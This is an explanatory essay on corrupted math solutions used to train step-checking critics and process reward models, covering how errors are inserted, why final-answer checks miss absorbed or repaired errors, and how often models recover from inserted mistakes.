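# Final-answer checking and step-level validity in corrupted math solutions

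## Corrupted solutions and the labels they need

Language models usually solve a math problem by writing a chain of steps that ends in an answer. Checking the answer is easy when an answer key exists, but checking the steps is harder, so researchers train models to do it. A critic reports whether and where a solution goes wrong, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. Training either kind of model requires solutions whose mistakes have already been located. A popular way to make such solutions is to alter a correct one with the aim of inserting an error. The result is called a corrupted solution.

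The main attraction of inserting errors is avoiding the cost of labeling by hand. For a test set of 3,400 model-written solutions, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics to mark the earliest error. Three annotators read each solution, a fourth and fifth joined if those three disagreed, and the team still discarded about 30% of the solutions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, add that hand-made labels go out of date as models change and that there is no answer key for a single step. An inserted error seems to avoid all of these problems, because whoever inserted it knows which step changed and what sort of mistake to look for. Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, relied on this knowledge when they built a set of 76,321 critiques.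 For some of the flawed solutions, they told the model writing the critique where the mistake was and what it was, which made the critique much easier to write.

But the editor knows only what it tried to do. Whether the attempt worked is a separate matter, and somebody has to confirm it.

### Three questions about an alteration

Take a problem of the primary-school kind. A teacher has 12 boxes of 8 pencils, gives away a quarter of the pencils and puts the rest in bags of 10. How many full bags does she get? A correct solution has four steps:

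1. 12 × 8 = 96 pencils.
2. A quarter of 96 is 24, so she gives away 24.
3. 96 − 24 = 72 pencils remain.
4. 72 pencils fill 7 bags of 10. The answer is 7.

Suppose a model is told to spoil step 3. Whether the text changed, whether a step is now invalid, and whether the final answer is now wrong are separate questions. If the model writes "three quarters of 96 is 72", the text has changed, but the step is valid and the final answer is still correct. If it writes "96 − 24 = 74", the step is invalid, but the final answer is still correct because 74 pencils also fill 7 bags.

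Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had people check the first two questions separately in *PRMBench*. The benchmark consists mostly of correct solutions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, modified to contain errors. Five volunteers inspected 10% of it and found that over 98% of the inspected items differed from the original, and that over 92% had a correct and reasonable modification. So in about 6% of the sample, the wording was new but the error was unsatisfactory in some way. Some of these modifications may have introduced a real but unreasonable error rather than leaving every step valid, but a 6% gap is large enough to matter in a test set.

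Chen and colleagues report a much lower pass rate, on a different test. They train one model to turn correct steps into subtly wrong ones and a critic to catch the errors. To test an altered step, a solver model continues the solution several times from both the original step and the altered one. Each continuation is called a rollout. The altered step counts as an error only if the solver succeeds in at least 75% of rollouts from the original step and in none from the altered one. Between 21.5% and 33.6% of altered steps passed, depending on how much training the error-inserting model had received. The steps that failed may still contain genuine errors, because the test also rejects an error if the solver sometimes recovers from it.

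### What makes a step invalid

Step-level validity means that a step follows from the problem and the steps before it, regardless of what comes after. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) define this formally for a solution written as a chain of steps *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ, …. Step *s*ₜ is "prefix-valid" if its conclusion can be derived, under a fixed set of rules, from the initial facts and the steps before *s*ₜ. This definition does not refer to the final answer. A corrupted chain in their scheme matches the correct chain up to some position *k*, has a step at *k* that is not prefix-valid, and draws its later steps from the corrupted state.

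Chi and Wang work with formal logic, where a symbolic prover can settle whether a conclusion is derivable. Mathematics written in ordinary prose has no fixed set of rules, so a judge has to decide how much justification each step needs. Zheng and colleagues' guidelines for annotators count wrong calculations, bad deductions and misapplied concepts as errors, along with missing conditions or justifications that affect the solution. A step that states something true can therefore still be an error if it omits such a condition or justification.

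Steps that follow an error are harder to label. If step 1 of the pencil solution is changed to 12 × 8 = 112 and the new number is carried forward, a quarter of 112 is 28, 84 pencils remain, and they fill 8 bags. Step 1 is clearly invalid. Step 2 applies correct arithmetic to a wrong number, and published conventions differ on how to label it.

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) puts such a step in a separate category, "accumulation error", for steps that are logically valid but rest on a wrong premise. A prompt in *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step checking on hard problems, counts a step as incorrect if it builds on earlier errors. The judge prompt in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reserves the label "new error" for a step that would be wrong even if every earlier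 step were correct, so on the natural reading step 2 would not get that label. Under the rules of *Beyond the First Error* (2025), a step that builds on the mistake is incorrect, while a later step that corrects it or starts a sound new approach is correct.

All of them would mark step 1, though, which is why most datasets record only the first invalid step. Zheng and colleagues adopt this convention because, they note, algebra done properly on a wrong value of *x* is hard to call either correct or incorrect. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) does the same, labeling a solution of *T* steps with a single number from 1 to *T* + 1, where *T* + 1 means that there is no error. The disagreement over inherited errors doesn't affect this label, since a step that inherits an error always has an invalid step before it.

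The convention loses information because a solution that makes an error and then corrects it gets the same label as one that never does. *Beyond the First Error* objects to this because models with long chains of reasoning often go back and correct themselves. Even though the critic only has to give a single number, its task can still be hard. Chi and Wang tested models on 100 of their synthetic chains, each seven to ten steps long. Gemini-3.1 found the first invalid step in 82.5% of them and GPT-4o in 16%.

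### Four ways to corrupt a solution

How likely an alteration is to produce a real error, and what becomes of that error later, depends a good deal on the method.

The method that changes the least is to edit one step and keep the rest. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, call their version error-injected self-editing, because the model that wrote the solution also edits it. The model samples several solutions to a problem, and the researchers pick one whose answer matches the key. For each step, the model then receives the problem, the earlier steps, the step itself and an instruction to make the calculation wrong, for example by changing a number, deleting a term or swapping two terms. The edited step must not mention the error. About ten tokens (words or fragments of words) change per step. Training then teaches the model to prefer the original step to the edited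 one. Each comparison covers a single step after a correct beginning and leaves out the later steps.

Xu and colleagues do not check that the edited step is invalid. They reason that mathematics is so sensitive to changes in numbers and symbols that even a small model will "almost certainly" insert an error, and their only filter limits how much the original and edited texts may differ. This seems too optimistic, since swapping the two factors in 12 × 8 leaves the step valid. The lack of checking may not matter much for their purpose, because adding the edited pairs raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 1.8 percentage points over training on whole solutions alone. A pair whose edited step is still valid only dilutes that kind of training, but it does more damage in a critic's training data because it teaches the critic to reject that valid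 step.

A second method inserts an error and lets a model continue from there. Xi and colleagues show a model a list of common errors with worked examples, then have it put a mistake into a correct solution at a known step and reason on to a final answer. If this doesn't produce a flawed solution, they retry up to 16 times. The text after the error reads naturally because a model generated it in the ordinary way, but the model may not carry the mistake forward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) uses this possibility in training, inserting exactly one error into the first step and rewarding the model for reaching the right answer anyway.

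One can instead remove the choice and recompute everything downstream. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, wrote a program that does this for GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. They needed tightly controlled errors to test whether a model trained on bad reasoning could recover through later reinforcement learning. The program uses pattern matching to find an equation with an equals sign and at least one operator. It alters the equation, recalculates the result where necessary, and replaces every later occurrence of the old value with the new one. It then recalculates the later equations in the same way and rewrites the answer. Changing 96 to 112 in the pencils example gives 28, 84 and 8.

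The program inserts six types of error, which Misra and colleagues drew from 601 wrong solutions by a small model: a miscalculation, a number with no source, a wrong operator, a wrong operand, an extra operation and a missing one. The sizes of the miscalculations follow a distribution fitted to the model's real ones. The program could not corrupt 560 of the 7,473 solutions, because they skipped or implied a step and so had no later equation to carry the altered value forward. Mechanical arithmetic can also produce absurd results, such as a class with 10.41722 brown-eyed students in one of their examples, which a critic could learn to spot without following the reasoning.

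The forgotten operation is unusual because it leaves a true equation. The program changes 14 + 2 = 16 to 14 = 14, but the surrounding sentence still presents the result as the total, which no longer follows. A checker that looked only at the arithmetic would pass the step, so validity has to be judged on the whole step, including its words.

Finally, a model can rewrite the whole solution. For part of the training data in *ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o turned each correct solution into three to five flawed versions, each with several errors spread over its steps. It also marked every step as correct or incorrect and named the type of each error. This method is the most flexible but requires the most trust, since the same model produces the errors and the labels in one pass. Ai and colleagues argue that the labels should be accurate because the errors are deliberate. Their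 filters remove badly formatted entries, contradictory labels (such as a step marked incorrect with no error type) and repetitive errors, but they would miss a valid step wrongly marked incorrect if the entry were well formatted and included an error type.

### Four things that can happen to the answer

The pencil problem is small enough to show the main outcomes side by side.

| Version | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Answer | First invalid step |
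|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 × 8 = 96 | a quarter of 96 is 24 | 96 − 24 = 72 | 7 | none |
| Propagated error | 12 × 8 = 112 | a quarter of 112 is 28 | 112 − 28 = 84 | 8 | 1 |
| Absorbed error | 12 × 8 = 96 | a quarter of 96 is 24 | 96 − 24 = 74 | 7 | 3 |
| Repaired error | 12 × 8 = 112 | a quarter of 96 is 24 | 96 − 24 = 72 | 7 | 1 |
| Harmless edit | 12 × 8 = 96 | a quarter of 96 is 24 | three quarters of 96 is 72 | 7 | none |

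A propagated error carries through later steps to a wrong final answer. An absorbed error leaves the final answer unchanged, whether or not later steps use it. Here, the last step uses the 74, but the answer stays the same because the teacher counts only full bags. A repaired error is one that a later step replaces with the right value or argument, whether or not the correction is stated. A harmless edit was meant to introduce an error but leaves every step valid.

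The method of corruption partly determines which of these versions results. The propagated and repaired versions above begin with the same false equation. Recomputing the later steps from that equation produces the propagated version, while editing only step 1 produces the repaired one. The repair doesn't require a model to notice the error, because the original step 2 already contained the 96. Recomputing doesn't guarantee a wrong answer either, since putting 74 into step 3 and recalculating correctly still gives 7.

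A final-answer check labels a solution correct if and only if its last answer matches the reference answer. It uses only the "Answer" column, so it gives the same label to the absorbed error, the repaired error and the harmless edit. Invalid steps with right answers also occur outside artificial data. Among the unaltered model solutions that Zheng and colleagues collected, 3.5% of those with right answers on GSM8K had an error in the steps, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

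Some researchers produce the combination on purpose. Misra and colleagues vary the reasoning and the answer separately, so one version of their data has corrupted steps with the correct answer restored. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tests whether model judges read the reasoning, and one of its alterations deletes the last quarter of a solution but keeps the final answer. On the pencil problem, this would remove step 4 and leave "72 pencils remain. The answer is 7", which many teachers would accept.

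The opposite combination, valid steps throughout and a wrong answer, should not occur if the answer counts as part of the last step and the answer key is right. Zheng and colleagues found a few apparent cases (under 1%), mostly on olympiad-level problems, and discarded them. Misra and colleagues also include a version with correct reasoning and a wrong answer swapped in, which makes the answer line the invalid step.

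| | Final answer matches the key | Final answer does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Every step valid** | Original solution; harmless edit | Empty, if the key is right |
| **At least one invalid step** | Absorbed error; repaired error | Propagated error |

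## Why an inserted error can leave the final answer unchanged

Most steps of a solution calculate with the results of earlier steps, so the steps after an altered one can be treated as a function *g* that takes the altered step's result and returns the final answer. Let *x* be the result the step should have produced and *x*′ the one it produces now. If the later steps contain no further mistakes, a final-answer check detects the error only when *g*(*x*′) differs from *g*(*x*).

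In the pencil problem, step 3 produces *x* = 72, the number of pencils left. Step 4 divides by 10 and rounds down, so *g*(*x*) = ⌊*x*/10⌋. Every whole number from 70 to 79 gives 7 full bags, so the final-answer check misses nine wrong values of step 3 and catches only those below 70 or above 79.

If *g* is one-to-one, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, any error in its input changes the final answer. A prompt in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) shows a model how to corrupt a solution to a shopping problem. Four apples at $2 and two oranges at $3 cost $14, but if 2 × 3 becomes 5, the total becomes $13. Here *g*(*x*) = 8 + *x*, which is one-to-one. The prompt still tells the model to pick an error that changes the final answer, which would be unnecessary if every error did.

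All this assumes that someone recalculates the later steps. If an editor changes one step and keeps the rest, the final answer stays the same whatever the error is. A model that writes the remaining steps itself may correct the error, in which case the error has been repaired rather than absorbed.

### How the error gets lost

The simplest case is an error in a quantity that no later step uses. Suppose the pencil solution includes a remark after step 2 that the 24 pencils given away would fill 24 ÷ 8 = 3 boxes. Changing the 3 to a 4 makes the remark false but doesn't affect the answer. Such errors also occur in real solutions. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines solutions with right answers and bad reasoning, written by a small model the researchers had trained by rewarding right answers alone. In one, the model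 had already found the right function, *f*(*n*) = *n*. It then wrote *f*(*f*(*n*)) as *n*² instead of *n* while arguing that no other function would work, but this didn't change the answer.

Other errors do reach the later steps but vanish there, because some operations give the same output for many inputs.

| Operation | Correct | With an error | Answer either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding down | 72 ÷ 10 = 7.2 | 74 ÷ 10 = 7.4 | 7 |
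| Rounding to the nearest ten | 19 × 4 = 76 | 19 × 4 = 78 | 80 |
| Taking the larger of two numbers | 6 × 7 = 42, 5 × 7 = 35 | 6 × 7 = 42, 5 × 7 = 30 | 42 |
| Remainder on division by 10 | 7 × 13 = 91 | 7 × 13 = 81 | 1 |
| Absolute value | *x* = 5 | *x* = −5 | 5 |
| Multiplying by zero | (17 + 6) × 0 = 23 × 0 | (17 + 6) × 0 = 24 × 0 | 0 |

Solving a linear equation involves none of these operations. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, built a test of step checking from equations such as 4*x* + 7 = 2*x* − 5, whose solution is *x* = −6. In one version, the line 2*x* = −12 becomes 2*x* = −10, and *x* = −5 follows. To create solutions with an invalid step and the right answer, they wrote the correct value back in at the end. A single error of this kind, carried forward correctly, could not have produced that value.

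Two errors can also cancel:

12 × 8 = 112
A quarter of 112 is 40
112 − 40 = 72

The first two lines are both wrong by 16, so the errors cancel in the subtraction. This can happen in solutions with several errors, like those in *ProJudge*, but not when a program inserts one error and recalculates everything after it, as the one Misra and colleagues wrote does.

In all of these cases some number in the solution is wrong, but a step can also be invalid when its stated result is right. Then *x*′ equals *x*, so *g* gives the same final answer. For example, to find the largest *t* with *t*² = 2*t*, a solver might divide both sides by *t* and get 2, which is correct, although the division drops the case *t* = 0. Or a solver might check that *n*² + *n* is even for *n* = 1, 2 and 3 and conclude that it is even for every *n*, which is true but doesn't follow from three examples.

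Mao, Kim and Zhou (2024) report a GPT-3.5 solution that misuses a theorem but reaches the correct answer. The problem, from *CHAMP*, a set of 270 high-school competition problems, asks for the smallest value of one expression minus another. The model applied a standard inequality to show that each expression is at least 3, then concluded that the smallest difference is 3 − 3 = 0. The answer is 0, but the reasoning is invalid because lower bounds on two expressions don't give a lower bound on their difference. For example, 3 and 10 are both at least 3, but 3 − 10 = −7.

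Errors of justification seem to be the most common kind, at least in one model's natural output. Of the 131 flaws that Mang and colleagues counted in solutions with correct answers, 73 were unchecked conditions, unproved assumptions or rules inferred from a few cases. Only 15 were plain errors that didn't affect the answer. The same difficulty arises in formal logic. Chi and Wang normally confirm an inserted error by testing that its conclusion can't be derived from the earlier steps. For errors such as applying a rule backwards or arguing in a circle, they check the form of the step instead, because its conclusion may still be true.

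### When few answers are possible

A yes/no question has only two possible answers, so a solution can contain an error and still give the right one. One CHAMP problem asks whether (*x*² − 1)(*y*² − 1) + 1985 = *z*² has any integer solutions. The reference solution compares remainders on division by 9. The product can leave a remainder of 0, 1, 3 or 6, while *z*² − 1985 can leave 2, 4, 5 or 8, so the two are never equal and the answer is no. If a solver mistakenly gave the remainder of 1985 as 2 instead of 5, the second list would become 2, 5, 7 and 8, which still has nothing in common with the first, so the answer would still be no.

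Suppose a wrong derivation's answer is independent of the answer key. If there are *k* options, each equally likely to be correct, and the derivation ends at option *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, the probability of a match is the sum of *q*ᵢ × 1/*k* over all the options. Since the *q*ᵢ add up to 1, this is 1/*k*, even if the derivation is much more likely to end at some options than others. The chance of a match is therefore 50% for a yes/no question, 25% for four choices, and 0.1% for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

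Both assumptions are too generous to the answer check. Real keys are not spread evenly. Mao and colleagues worked out the score of a rule that does no mathematics and always gives the commonest answer of the right type, such as "no" for a yes/no question or 0 for a number. It gets 33.0% of CHAMP right. (GPT-3.5, working through the problems step by step, got 28.5%.)

A model may also be more likely than chance to reach the correct answer after a wrong derivation. When Mang and colleagues made their model give only an answer, the correct one was among its 64 most likely candidates for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems where the model had earlier jumped to a correct answer without deriving it. They suspect that the model had memorized some answers in training. If so, a large range of possible answers offers less protection against a wrong derivation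 ending in the correct answer than 1/*k* suggests.

### Where the error sits and what kind it is

If 72 and 74 give the same result at some step, every later step that depends only on that result will also agree. Each remaining step is therefore another chance for the error to disappear, and once it has, these later steps can't bring it back. In the pencil problem, a wrong number of bags in step 4 always changes the final answer, but nine wrong whole numbers in step 3 leave it unchanged. In step 1, twelve do (if half pencils are allowed), because any total from 94 to 106 still leads to 7 bags.

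Whether the answer changes also depends on the kind of error. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* uses near misses, in which a number is shifted by one or two, has two digits swapped, or has a single digit changed. Shifting the 72 in step 3 by one or two in either direction leaves the answer at 7. Swapping its digits gives 27 pencils and 2 bags, and changing one digit affects the answer only if it is the first digit. A cruder mistake, adding 24 instead of subtracting it, gives 120 pencils and 12 bags. So when a solution involves rounding, the subtle errors that a critic most needs to learn are also the most likely to pass the answer check.

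Experiments on whole datasets usually let a model write the ending, so their figures mix absorbed errors with repaired ones. They still suggest that later errors do more damage. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), a wrong number at step 2 of a GSM8K solution lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 14.64%, while one at the final step lowered it by 51.69%. The paper attributes this to models becoming more committed to a line of reasoning as they near the end. Having fewer steps left to absorb or repair the error probably contributes too. The type of error also matters. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), which compared five kinds of disturbance, arithmetic errors lowered accuracy the most, by an average of 18%.

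Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a much smaller effect on GSM8K. They changed a number or an operator in correct solutions by Google's Gemma-2-9B, cut the text off after the altered step and had the model continue. Only 3.9% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer. They placed the errors no later than three quarters of the way through the solutions, which may partly explain the smaller effect. With the same type of error on a harder arithmetic task, 64.5% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer. Task difficulty predicted the outcome far better than the type of error did.

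Difficulty can outweigh the answer format too. Across 29 subjects of an exam, the share of continuations that ended wrong ranged from 7.5% to 53.7%, even though every question had four options. So the function *g* and the 1/*k* rule describe solutions that somebody recalculates, or derivations unrelated to the key, but they poorly predict what a capable model will do with a mistake.

### Absorbed errors and harmless edits

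A final-answer check correctly passes a solution with a harmless edit, but when it passes one with an absorbed error, the result is a missed error, meaning an invalid solution labeled as valid.

Looking for changed numbers doesn't separate them. Mazdarani and Toxtli also include valid but roundabout solutions, such as one that starts by doubling both sides of the equation:

8*x* + 14 = 4*x* − 10
4*x* = −24
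*x* = −6

Every line before the last differs from the standard solution, but none is wrong. In the pencil solution with 74 in place of 72, only one digit has changed, but a step is invalid. In both cases, the intermediate numbers change and the final answer stays the same.

Distinguishing a true error from a superficial change requires reading the altered step. When GPT-4o altered correct solutions for *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?* (2025), the answer sometimes stayed the same, so the researchers sorted the changes by hand into true errors and superficial ones. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) takes individual steps out of their solutions before altering them, then asks model judges whether each altered step still follows from its premises, without using the final answer.

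### Proofs and long competition problems

In a proof problem, the only answer is the statement to be proved, which the problem already gives. In the terms used above, *k* is 1, and every attempt that ends with that statement matches the key. Any error must be in the argument, and it need not change the last line. The gaps listed in a judge prompt in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) are examples of such errors. They include a missing case, an unchecked condition of a theorem, a false appeal to symmetry, and an unverified construction.

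The final answer to a competition problem often reflects only the easy half of the work. Another CHAMP problem asks for the smallest value of |36ᵐ − 5ⁿ| for positive whole numbers *m* and *n*. GPT-4 tried a few small values, found that 36 − 25 = 11, and stopped. Its answer of 11 is correct, even though it left out most of the problem, which is proving that larger powers can't come closer. Since 36ᵐ ends in 6 and 5ⁿ ends in 5, the difference must end in 1 or 9. The only such values below 11 are 1 and 9, and divisibility by 7 and by 9 rules them out.

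Mao and colleagues created more cases like this when they rewrote proof problems to have checkable answers. "Prove that *n*⁴ + 4ⁿ is never prime for *n* > 1" became a question about how many values of *n* from 1 to 99 make the expression prime. A solver who tests the first five values and guesses that no later value works will get the correct answer, 1.

Final-answer accuracy is the share of solutions whose answer matches the key, so it misses mistakes in solutions that still reach the right answer. Full-solution accuracy is the share with no mistake anywhere, and was measured by reading each solution and marking its first wrong step.

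| Model | Final answer, problem only | Final answer, with hints | Full solution, problem only | Full solution, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.3% | 32.8% | 6.0% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4 | 54.4% | 52.9% | 17.6% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 56.7% | 68.7% | 22.4% | 44.8% |
| PaLM 2 Medium | 19.1% | 14.7% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

The exact figures matter little today because these models are several generations old and each row covers fewer than 70 problems. The GPT-4 row is still useful because it shows an improvement that checking only the final answers would have missed. Hints and relevant theorems nearly doubled the share of sound solutions, while final-answer accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

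Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) measure the same gap in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They took correct solutions, made the reasoning invalid while keeping the answer, and checked every item by hand. They shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, had a model write a circular argument, or removed a fact from the problem itself. For example, deleting "of 8 pencils" from the pencil problem would leave the text of the solution unchanged, but its first step would use a number that the problem no longer gives.

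A final-answer check would pass all of these solutions. Graders who read the reasoning did better but were still unreliable. Claude Fable 5, the best of nine models, marked down 83.4% of the solutions, while GPT-5 marked down only 51.6%. People given the easier problems caught 74.5%. Deleted steps were especially hard for both models and people to detect. People did little better than chance on them, perhaps because every sentence left in such a solution can be true.

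## How later steps repair an inserted error

Later steps may repair an error even if they can't absorb it. In the shopping problem, writing 2 × 3 = 5 changes the total only if the next line adds 5 to the 8. If that line adds 6, the total is $14 again and the solution passes a final-answer check. Repair depends on who writes the steps after the error, and it doesn't require rounding or a short list of possible answers.

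### Keeping the old ending

If an editor changes only step 1 of the pencil solution so that it gives 112, step 2 still takes a quarter of 96, so the solution contradicts itself but ends with the correct answer. Any single edit of this kind leaves the final answer unchanged unless it alters the step that states the answer. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* makes its number changes this way, using a fixed rule to alter the number without having a model rewrite the later steps.

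A judge can catch this kind of error without doing arithmetic, by noticing that 112 has changed to 96. A critic trained on many such solutions might learn to look for mismatched numbers, which would not help when a wrong number carries through consistently.

The same paper also tests a consistent version, in which one wrong number replaces the correct final answer wherever it appears. In the pencil solution, step 4 would then have 72 pencils filling 8 bags. This makes the last step match the wrong answer, but it also moves the error to that step and leaves all the earlier steps valid.

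### Letting a model write the ending

A model that continues from an altered step still has the original problem in its context, so it may work out the right value. *Fragile Thoughts* gives examples from GSM8K solutions with an inserted arithmetic error. In one problem, a boy with 14 buttons gets 42 more, and the altered solution gives him 54 in total. GPT-4o-mini propagated the error by halving 54 and answering 27 instead of 28. In another, the altered solution gives 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash repaired this openly, using 33 and noting that the partial solution contained a typo. Mistral Large also used 33. Its response began by proposing to correct any mistakes but never identified the mistake.

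The experiment gave 13 models 100 partial solutions, with and without an arithmetic error. These are the shares of final answers that were correct for seven of them:

| Model | Correct start | Start with an arithmetic error |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% | 96% |
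| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

Differences of a few points mean little with 100 problems, but the trend with model size is clear. When a strong model finishes the solution, you can tell almost nothing from the final answer about whether the beginning contained an error of this kind.

A solution can also reach a wrong final answer when the altered step is valid. Changing only the units, for example from 240 minutes to 14,400 seconds, lowered average accuracy from 94.8% to 86.2%. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been right in another unit, since many of the questions didn't specify one. But when a model did make an error, the first invalid step came after the edit.

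### Silent repair in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long passage of "thinking" before their answer, and they can repair an error in either part. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared repairs in the two parts. For each problem in GSM8K and MATH500 (500 problems from MATH), GPT-5 wrote the start of a thinking passage, inserted an arithmetic error at the first plausible calculation and stopped. The tested model then continued the thinking and wrote its answer.

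In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted error is 3 + 4 = 6. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, continued from this error and calculated that she has 10 eggs left and earns $20. It then ended its thinking and, without mentioning the earlier 6, wrote an answer in which 3 + 4 = 7, nine eggs remain and she earns $18.

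Three R1-based models silently repaired the error in the answer on 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems and 41% to 59% of MATH500 problems. On GSM8K, they corrected it within their thinking less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, more often corrected the error within its thinking, doing so on 42.7% of GSM8K problems and 81.9% of MATH500 problems. It silently repaired the error in the answer on another 20.1% of GSM8K problems.

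Phan and colleagues then varied the context around the error. The table shows how often solutions to GSM8K problems had wrong reasoning but the right answer.

| Model | Original set-up | "Wait" added after the error | Thinking ended after the error | Question hidden | Answer told to rely on the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 3.0% | 80.5% | 12.1% | 12.2% |
| R1-8B | 55.1% | 21.8% | 67.3% | 41.4% | 31.6% |
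| R1-14B | 77.4% | 31.5% | 77.6% | 62.0% | 55.3% |
| R1-32B | 74.0% | 30.3% | 80.1% | 66.8% | 62.6% |

Adding "Wait" lowered these rates because more of the repairs happened openly, in the thinking. Ending the thinking immediately meant repairs could happen only in the answer, and Qwen3-4B then made most of its repairs there.

Phan and colleagues conclude that the models have a hidden ability to detect errors. They rule out memorized answers fairly convincingly, since the rate was still 49% to 72% after GPT-5 rewrote the problems with new names and numbers. They also hid the question to rule out the possibility that models ignore the thinking and solve the problem again. This test is weaker, because an arithmetic slip leaves its inputs in the text. The passage about the eggs still mentions the 3 and the 4, so a model can add them again without detecting the error.

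The models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. When they solved GSM8K without any inserted error, wrong thinking led to a right answer on at most 1.9% of all problems. Among only the problems with wrong thinking, the share was 5% to 11%, still much lower than after an inserted error. Part of the gap must come from differences in the problems involved. A model's own errors tend to occur on problems that are hard for it, while GPT-5 put an error into every problem, including the easy ones. A set of corrupted solutions can therefore contain far more repaired errors than a model's ordinary output.

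### Why recovery rates differ

Experiments that insert errors disagree widely on how well models recover. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) report one of the most favorable results in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They took 600 olympiad problems that nine reasoning models could all solve, interrupted each model's own correct reasoning at one of five points, added a wrong step or a false fact, and sampled eight continuations. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight reached the right answer, and in most conditions the models scored close to perfect. Phrases of doubt such as "let me check" often came before a recovery.

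Some of these apparent recoveries may have started from a step that was already correct. The paper illustrates its wrong steps with a problem about a two-digit number *n*, where putting a 5 in front of *n* gives a number 12 less than 9*n*. In the supposedly wrong step, the new number is written as 500 + *n* and set equal to 9*n* − 12. This is correct and gives *n* = 64, so later steps have nothing to repair.

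Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found much worse recovery. They started R1-based models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with an entire line of thinking that had reached a wrong answer or solved a slightly different problem. Accuracy fell sharply. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised it, but at best to about half of what the models achieved without the inserted thinking.

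The extent of the corruption probably explains most of this disagreement. A single wrong step leaves the rest of the reasoning intact, but a complete wrong argument has its own conclusion and sometimes its own checks. The wrong arguments also came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and only from problems it got wrong at least once in five attempts, so they skew towards harder problems.

A comparison on one model supports this explanation. In the experiment by Phan and colleagues, Qwen3-4B recovered on 63% of GSM8K problems, counting both open and silent repairs. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) reports 13.8% for the same model and dataset. Difficulty can't explain the lower rate, because Li and colleagues used only problems that the model had solved in four out of four attempts. They had GPT-5 replace about a tenth of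 the solution with a passage written to mislead, whereas Phan and colleagues inserted one arithmetic slip.

The choice of problems also affects the results. Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 points to arithmetic errors in *Fragile Thoughts*, yet only 12.4% of its GSM8K continuations ended in a wrong answer in Jia and Mu's experiment. Both used the same dataset and similar errors, but Jia and Mu altered the model's own solutions to the 55% of questions it had answered correctly.

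They also sorted the continuations by what happened to the error. "Bypass" means the model reached the right answer without acknowledging the error, which covers both absorbed errors and silent repairs. "Self-correction" means the model openly repaired the error. For Gemma-2-9B, the mix of outcomes changes with difficulty, from GSM8K to MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks).

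| Task | Accuracy without errors | Bypass | Self-correction | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The propagation rates in the last column are more reliable than the figures in the two columns before it. When Jia and Mu tried four different prompts for the model that sorted the continuations, the propagation rate didn't depend on the prompt, but bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% of the continuations that hadn't propagated the error. Where two human annotators disagreed with the original labels, they usually chose bypass. They also found that some answers on BIG-Bench Hard had been scored wrongly. In a random sample, they found 24% propagation, compared with 44% under the original labels. Propagation still rises with difficulty after this correction, since the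 annotators found none on GSM8K and 15% on MMLU.

The size of the error had little effect on how often it propagated. The propagation rate differed by at most four points between adding 1 to a number, doubling it, and doubling it and adding 3. Later arithmetic absorbs small errors more easily, but a model that recomputes the value recovers from a large error as readily as from a small one.

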